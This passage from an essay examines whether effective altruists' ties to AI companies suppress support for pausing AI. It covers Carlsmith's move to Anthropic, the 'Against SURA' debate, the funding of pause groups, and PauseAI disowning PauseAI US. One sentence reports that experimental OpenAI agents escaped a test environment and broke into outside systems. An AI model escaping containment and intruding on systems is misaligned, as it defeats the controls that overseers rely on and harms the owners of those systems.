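The argument about insiders came to apply to Carlsmith himself when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent years at Open Philanthropy writing about AI systems that seek power or hide their aims. His new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. He took the job despite writing that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had a significant chance of destroying humanity's whole future. He showed his essay to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it, but said he spoke only for himself.

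The usual argument for such a move is that somebody will shape Claude anyway, and a worried person may do it better. Elmore dismissed this argument, calling the essay "grade A cope". In Shapira's *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, she said that nobody could both be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

Her fuller answer, written in late 2025, was that effective altruists have almost no appreciation of how hard it is to change the industry from within. She argued that people who try are quickly captured and then rationalise together, using habits of argument flexible enough to excuse almost anything. She also expected the only meaningful technical safety work to come after a pause, with an outside regulator in charge. If she is right, Carlsmith is giving up his independence for work that can't achieve much yet.

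Some insiders keep their independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who told Elmore that he had struggled with courage there, left in 2024 and criticised the company publicly. His case supports her claim about the pressure on insiders but shows that they can resist it, at least by leaving. Calling Carlsmith a sellout doesn't show whether he can make Claude safer. Evidence that safety staff had delayed a dangerous release, or had tried and failed, would be much more informative, though Anthropic's critics would still want to weigh it against the respectability that people like Carlsmith bring to the company.

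### Scott Alexander's fallback

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, published the best-known defence of staying inside AI companies, *Against SURA*, in October 2026. It attacks a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined its supporters as people who think that companies worried about alignment should stop even if their rivals don't, that worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if no other country does.

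Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail and wants a fallback, Plan C, to be ready. According to Vitalik Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the most safety-minded companies would race to build a lead over the others, agree to pause among themselves just before AI became extremely dangerous, and spend the time gained on making one system safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. If every worried employee had already quit, nobody would be left in those companies to carry out the plan.

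Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts much of the framework. He agrees that a global pause may well fail and that many of the good outcomes would then depend on the fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also doubts that quitting and raising the alarm would ruin Plan C. He says extreme versions might hurt it, but he expects, without being certain, that reasonable ones would help both plans.

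Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. He says it amounts to the crude nationalist case for racing, in which the good side must build powerful AI before the bad side does. Each side in a race can believe it is the good one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice was a mutual pause including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree to pause.

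Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a possible middle course in which a company stops capability research on its own, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This would keep safety-minded people in the company and avoid giving up the race permanently. Irving argues that it could be easier than a coordinated pause because a company can set terms that suit its own teams.

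Elmore holds only part of the position Alexander argues against. She wants employees to quit, but she wrote in the June 2025 thread that PauseAI doesn't advocate unilateral pauses, although she disagreed somewhat with the claim that they would be bad. The treaty she wants is a version of Alexander's Plan A. They mostly disagree about what people should do while there is no treaty. Alexander would keep some people at Anthropic in case a treaty never comes, whereas Elmore thinks their presence there makes one less likely.

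According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander also claimed that SURA had become the consensus among effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong. That may be an exaggeration. Pace wrote that many people found Alexander's position morally wrong, and that he was facing criticism from people he respected. They wrote on personal blogs and LessWrong, not on behalf of any EA organisation.

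## What the record shows about funding, opinion and conduct

If money, jobs and friendship explain why effective altruists gave the pause campaign so little support, funders with a stake in an AI company should avoid pause groups more than other funders do. Opposition to a pause should also be strongest among people closest to the companies. Grant records mostly go against the prediction about funders. The prediction about insiders is harder to check, though the events of 2026 count against its simplest form.

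### Who pays for the pause groups

Elmore's main evidence about funders is a private exchange. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause as a policy or a campaign goal, and made her feel stupid so that she would drop it. Her claim that the real reason was Anthropic looks like an inference. A Forum user pointed out to her that a funder may turn a group down because it strongly opposes the group or because it thinks the group falls just short of its funding standard.

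She did find other backers. In late 2025 she named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. PauseAI US still had only three staff and a projected budget of $440,000. An individual donor had given it $90,000, equal to about a fifth of that budget.

SFF fits her theory poorly. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round and still provides much of SFF's money. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. If a stake in Anthropic made donors avoid pause groups, he should be among the people least likely to fund one.

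But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list includes $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for PauseAI, the international body. Tallinn gave its German branch another $38,000. Together, these grants are more than three times the budget Elmore projected for PauseAI US. About a third of the money came from Moskovitz, whose grantmaker she accuses of protecting Anthropic. The 2025 list also included $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, want an international halt.

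Independent assessors recommend SFF's grants, guided by the funders' priorities, so neither man necessarily picked PauseAI himself. Moskovitz had also moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit by then, and Elmore could argue that Moskovitz became more generous once he had no personal profit to lose. We also can't infer what Open Philanthropy was thinking in 2023 from a grant made in 2026, after public debate about AI had changed a great deal. Still, the grant makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's early investors are generally unwilling to fund campaigns for a pause.

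A commenter in a 2026 LessWrong discussion gave a conflicting account, saying that SFF had blocked all money for PauseAI because it had blocked money for advocacy in general. The commenter said SFF had also ruled out anything resembling a call for violence, defined broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. Neither reason was about Anthropic. SFF may have lifted the block later in the year, or the commenter may have been describing an older decision. PauseAI is missing from the 2024 and 2025 lists, which is consistent with a block in those years. A ban on all advocacy is less consistent with the $772,000 SFF gave to the Center for AI Safety's political arm in 2025.

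PauseAI US is missing from all three years, so the SFF money Elmore mentioned presumably came earlier or by another route. Two groups want the same halt, and in 2026 two of Anthropic's early investors funded one of them but apparently not PauseAI US. A wish to protect Anthropic from a pause can't explain the difference. Elmore's attacks on the company or her conduct more generally might explain it, or PauseAI US may never have applied.

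Other funders have not been much more generous. The Future of Life Institute, which has no known shares in Anthropic, was PauseAI's largest single funder when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026, roughly as Elmore's theory would predict. But money was short nearly everywhere. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the British group had no funding beyond June 2026, and one reader worked out that it might have a month to find £25,000. Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups had been very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, which received $23,000 in the 2026 SFF round, and so has a stake in the question as well as experience of it.

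Confrontational campaigners can raise money, though. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has said that ControlAI's budget is about ten times his own group's. ControlAI called company safety policies "safetywashing" in 2023, so hostility to Anthropic evidently doesn't put off every donor. Street-level organising in particular seems to be short of money, and the reluctance to fund it extends well beyond funders who own shares.

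### What Forum users say they want

The survey of Forum users that a commenter quoted against Elmore in 2025 gives a rough idea of opinion. Of those who answered, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. Another 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or AI crossed a particular threshold. In total, 60% supported some kind of halt, while 5% wanted to accelerate AI "in a safe US lab". The rest preferred other regulation (31%) or were neutral (5%).

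The commenter gave no date or sample size, so the 5% could be a handful of people. The 60% also includes people who disagree about timing. Only 39% wanted a halt now or for ever, while 21% preferred to wait for a trigger, which is closer to Carl Shulman's position than to Elmore's.

The 5% also doesn't measure sympathy for Anthropic, because someone who admired the company could easily have chosen other regulation, or a pause at a threshold, without wanting anyone to go faster. But most of the Forum users who answered the survey did not reject a pause outright.

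Those users chose to answer, so they are not a random sample of effective altruists, and they probably care more than most about pausing AI. They may also have little to do with grants or with the companies. Elmore made a similar point when another user suggested that EA's views were mixed. She thought younger and less involved people on the site liked a pause about as much as the public did, and that the problem was the Bay Area core doing direct work. This is a fair objection to the survey, but she had no figures for the core either. Testing her prediction would require asking grantmakers, company employees and ordinary members the same question.

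The Forum's 2024 donation election is similar evidence. PauseAI US ranked very well but finished just below the places that received money. Elmore spent a great deal of time answering what she called very demanding questions. Some donors who read the discussion gave to her separately, and she judged the effort worth it financially, though she wasn't sure whether they would have given anyway. Her group is unlikely to have ranked so high if the subject were taboo in the movement. But members gave up nothing by voting, and the result didn't affect what the large funders did.

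The user who thought opinion was mixed noted that her posts about AI had mostly scored well over two years. Two comments in which she complained that EA was too cosy with the AI industry scored 51 and 39. A post in which she told readers that many of them were selling out and deluded scored 3, from 60 votes. These votes suggest that tone mattered, and that forum users were much more willing to hear that the movement was too close to the companies than that they were personally corrupt.

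### Reputation and mistaken identity

Elmore says people who worried about AI feared looking like cranks well before the companies became rich. That fear could have outlasted the conditions that produced it, and it affects people with nothing to gain from Anthropic. Fournes says, for example, that people like Yoshua Bengio, an academic and pioneer of modern AI, deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position, and that this makes the group look less popular than it is. When a reader raised the group's reputation, Fournes accepted that one could describe the problem as advocacy having lower status than research.

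Others doubted the campaigners' methods. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* accused the group of copying the climate movement without understanding how social movements work. The critic argued that climate activists could point to a scientific consensus while AI campaigners had nothing comparable, and that blockading a company's office would only make them look like caricature doomsayers.

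Stop AI is the group that uses illegal blockades, though, and people sometimes blame PauseAI for what Stop AI does. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Stop AI disrupting an EA conference. A Forum user blamed PauseAI after protesters interrupted a talk with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer, but withdrew the accusation after checking with a friend and learning that it had been Stop AI. Elmore replied that Stop AI's founders "really did us dirty" by choosing such a similar name.

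Elmore's posts also don't give a full picture of what PauseAI US does. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes the group's conference in Washington, which included a lobbying workshop, meetings in congressional offices and a protest outside the Capitol. The author, who attended in a personal capacity, thought it was "really, really good" and wanted to see more work like it.

### PauseAI disowns PauseAI US

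PauseAI had been trying for some time to separate itself from PauseAI US, Elmore's group. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes told potential donors that PauseAI US was a separate entity with different leaders and a different approach. One reader thought this was not nearly enough and wanted donors to first see a more candid history of how the two groups had developed together.

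Around the beginning of September 2026, PauseAI went further and told its supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It said it endorsed pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered a breach of its commitment to non-violence. It said the movement would not win "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". It also thought the AI safety community was starting to change its mind, and would support a pause if campaigners made it easy for people to change their position.

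Elmore sees that community very differently. She had written of people who work for AI companies or defend them that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique", because they didn't want to hear that they were doing wrong. As one critic summarised her case for confrontation, polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and an angry argument may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also thought that calling people out brought in donations and recruits. The critic found none of this decisive, and suspected that harsh moral condemnation had not helped animals very much.

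Many people who disliked Elmore's conduct still objected to PauseAI's reasoning. Several said it was absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since people have to judge whom they can trust. According to another commenter, Richard Ngo worried that PauseAI was becoming too conciliatory to acknowledge malicious actors. Others defended the rule as practical. They argued that an organisation can document a broken promise but can't know what is in someone's mind, and that its members will repeat whatever it says.

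The argument soon turned to Elmore's call for Nuremberg trials for AI developers. Some readers took this as a demand to punish people under laws made after the fact, and one said the call ruined any chance of cooperation with safety researchers inside the companies, who might otherwise give campaigners evidence. A defender replied that societies use criminal trials in place of violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might already apply.

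Yudkowsky's reaction counts most against Elmore's theory. He wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change the organisation's name to do it, though he added that he was not endorsing every line of the statement. He wants AI development stopped at least as much as Elmore does, so it is very hard to attribute his view to a wish to please Anthropic.

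Money may still have influenced the split. The commenter who described SFF's block thought PauseAI had become anxious about upsetting large funders and their allies, who were angry largely because of PauseAI US. If so, funders affected what a campaign group was willing to say, which is close to what Elmore has warned about. But by the commenter's account, the funders objected to her group's behaviour, not to its demand for a pause.

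### Do radicals help moderates?

Elmore's defenders often appeal to the radical flank effect. Liron Shapira, who thinks she sometimes judges people without giving enough reasons, said that seeing her go further made it easier for him to speak more strongly. But one person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group after assuming that it endorsed her approach, and another said they had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of the American group's actions.

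Research on other movements gives some support to the idea that radical groups help moderate ones. Herbert Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, found that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups grew as militant ones became prominent in the 1960s. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants supported a moderate group more after also reading about a radical one, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. Radical tactics such as destroying property produced this effect, but radical aims alone did not.

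Some evidence also comes from real protests. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. This was a correlation in one campaign, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

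All of this depends on people telling the groups apart. PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name and a demand, and the two people put off by the American group had blamed the whole movement, so PauseAI had a good reason to want a clear separation. The climate and animal studies also measured how outsiders reacted to disruptive protest. Elmore's tactics are legal and fairly mild, and she is radical mostly in what she says about effective altruists, the people she once hoped would fund and join the campaign. The studies don't show how people respond when they are the ones under attack.

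### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

By 2026 some of the companies had begun to talk about slowing down. Around June, PauseAI's newsletter, as listed by Reletter, reported that Anthropic had called for a mechanism to pause AI development. Anthropic wanted governments and developers to be able to slow or briefly halt frontier work so that society and alignment research could catch up. By September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers were suing four AI companies, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

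AI company employees had also spoken up. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 people working at the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. The signatories were a minority, since Anthropic alone employs more than 5,000 people. But if close ties to the companies reliably stopped people from asking for a slowdown, far fewer should have signed.

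*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, then accused effective altruists of planning an effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support, and Wang traced both to EA. Page Hedley of Guidelight had held a Forum account since 2015 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had donated to a political committee whose money came largely from a group that Anthropic funds. Encode's backers included SFF.

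SFF lists a $516,000 grant to Encode in 2025, which confirms that link. Most of the other evidence shows only that people knew one another or had donors in common. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed. The letter also disclosed its support from both non-profits, which would be unusual in a secret campaign. To show premeditation, Wang would need evidence of planning, such as messages or drafts from before the July incident.

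Elmore concludes that the money and friendships around Anthropic suppress calls for a pause, while Wang concludes that many of the same connections manufacture calls for a slowdown. Both mostly infer motives from who knows and funds whom. They can't both be right in their strongest forms, and by late 2026 it was very hard to defend the idea that EA's ties to the companies generally keep people from advocating a slowdown.

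A narrower version of Elmore's claim is more plausible. Ties to AI companies could discourage the kind of campaign Elmore wants, which treats the companies as opponents, even if they don't discourage people from signing a letter like *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to act and did not ask anyone to boycott, leave or protest against the companies. A person with friends or shares at Anthropic gives up little by signing such a letter, and may even welcome rules that also bind Anthropic's rivals. Ties don't always prevent public criticism, however. The Center for AI Safety publicly attacked Anthropic's safety record in November, although SFF's lists include $1,146,000 of Tallinn's money for the Center in 2024 and more in 2026.
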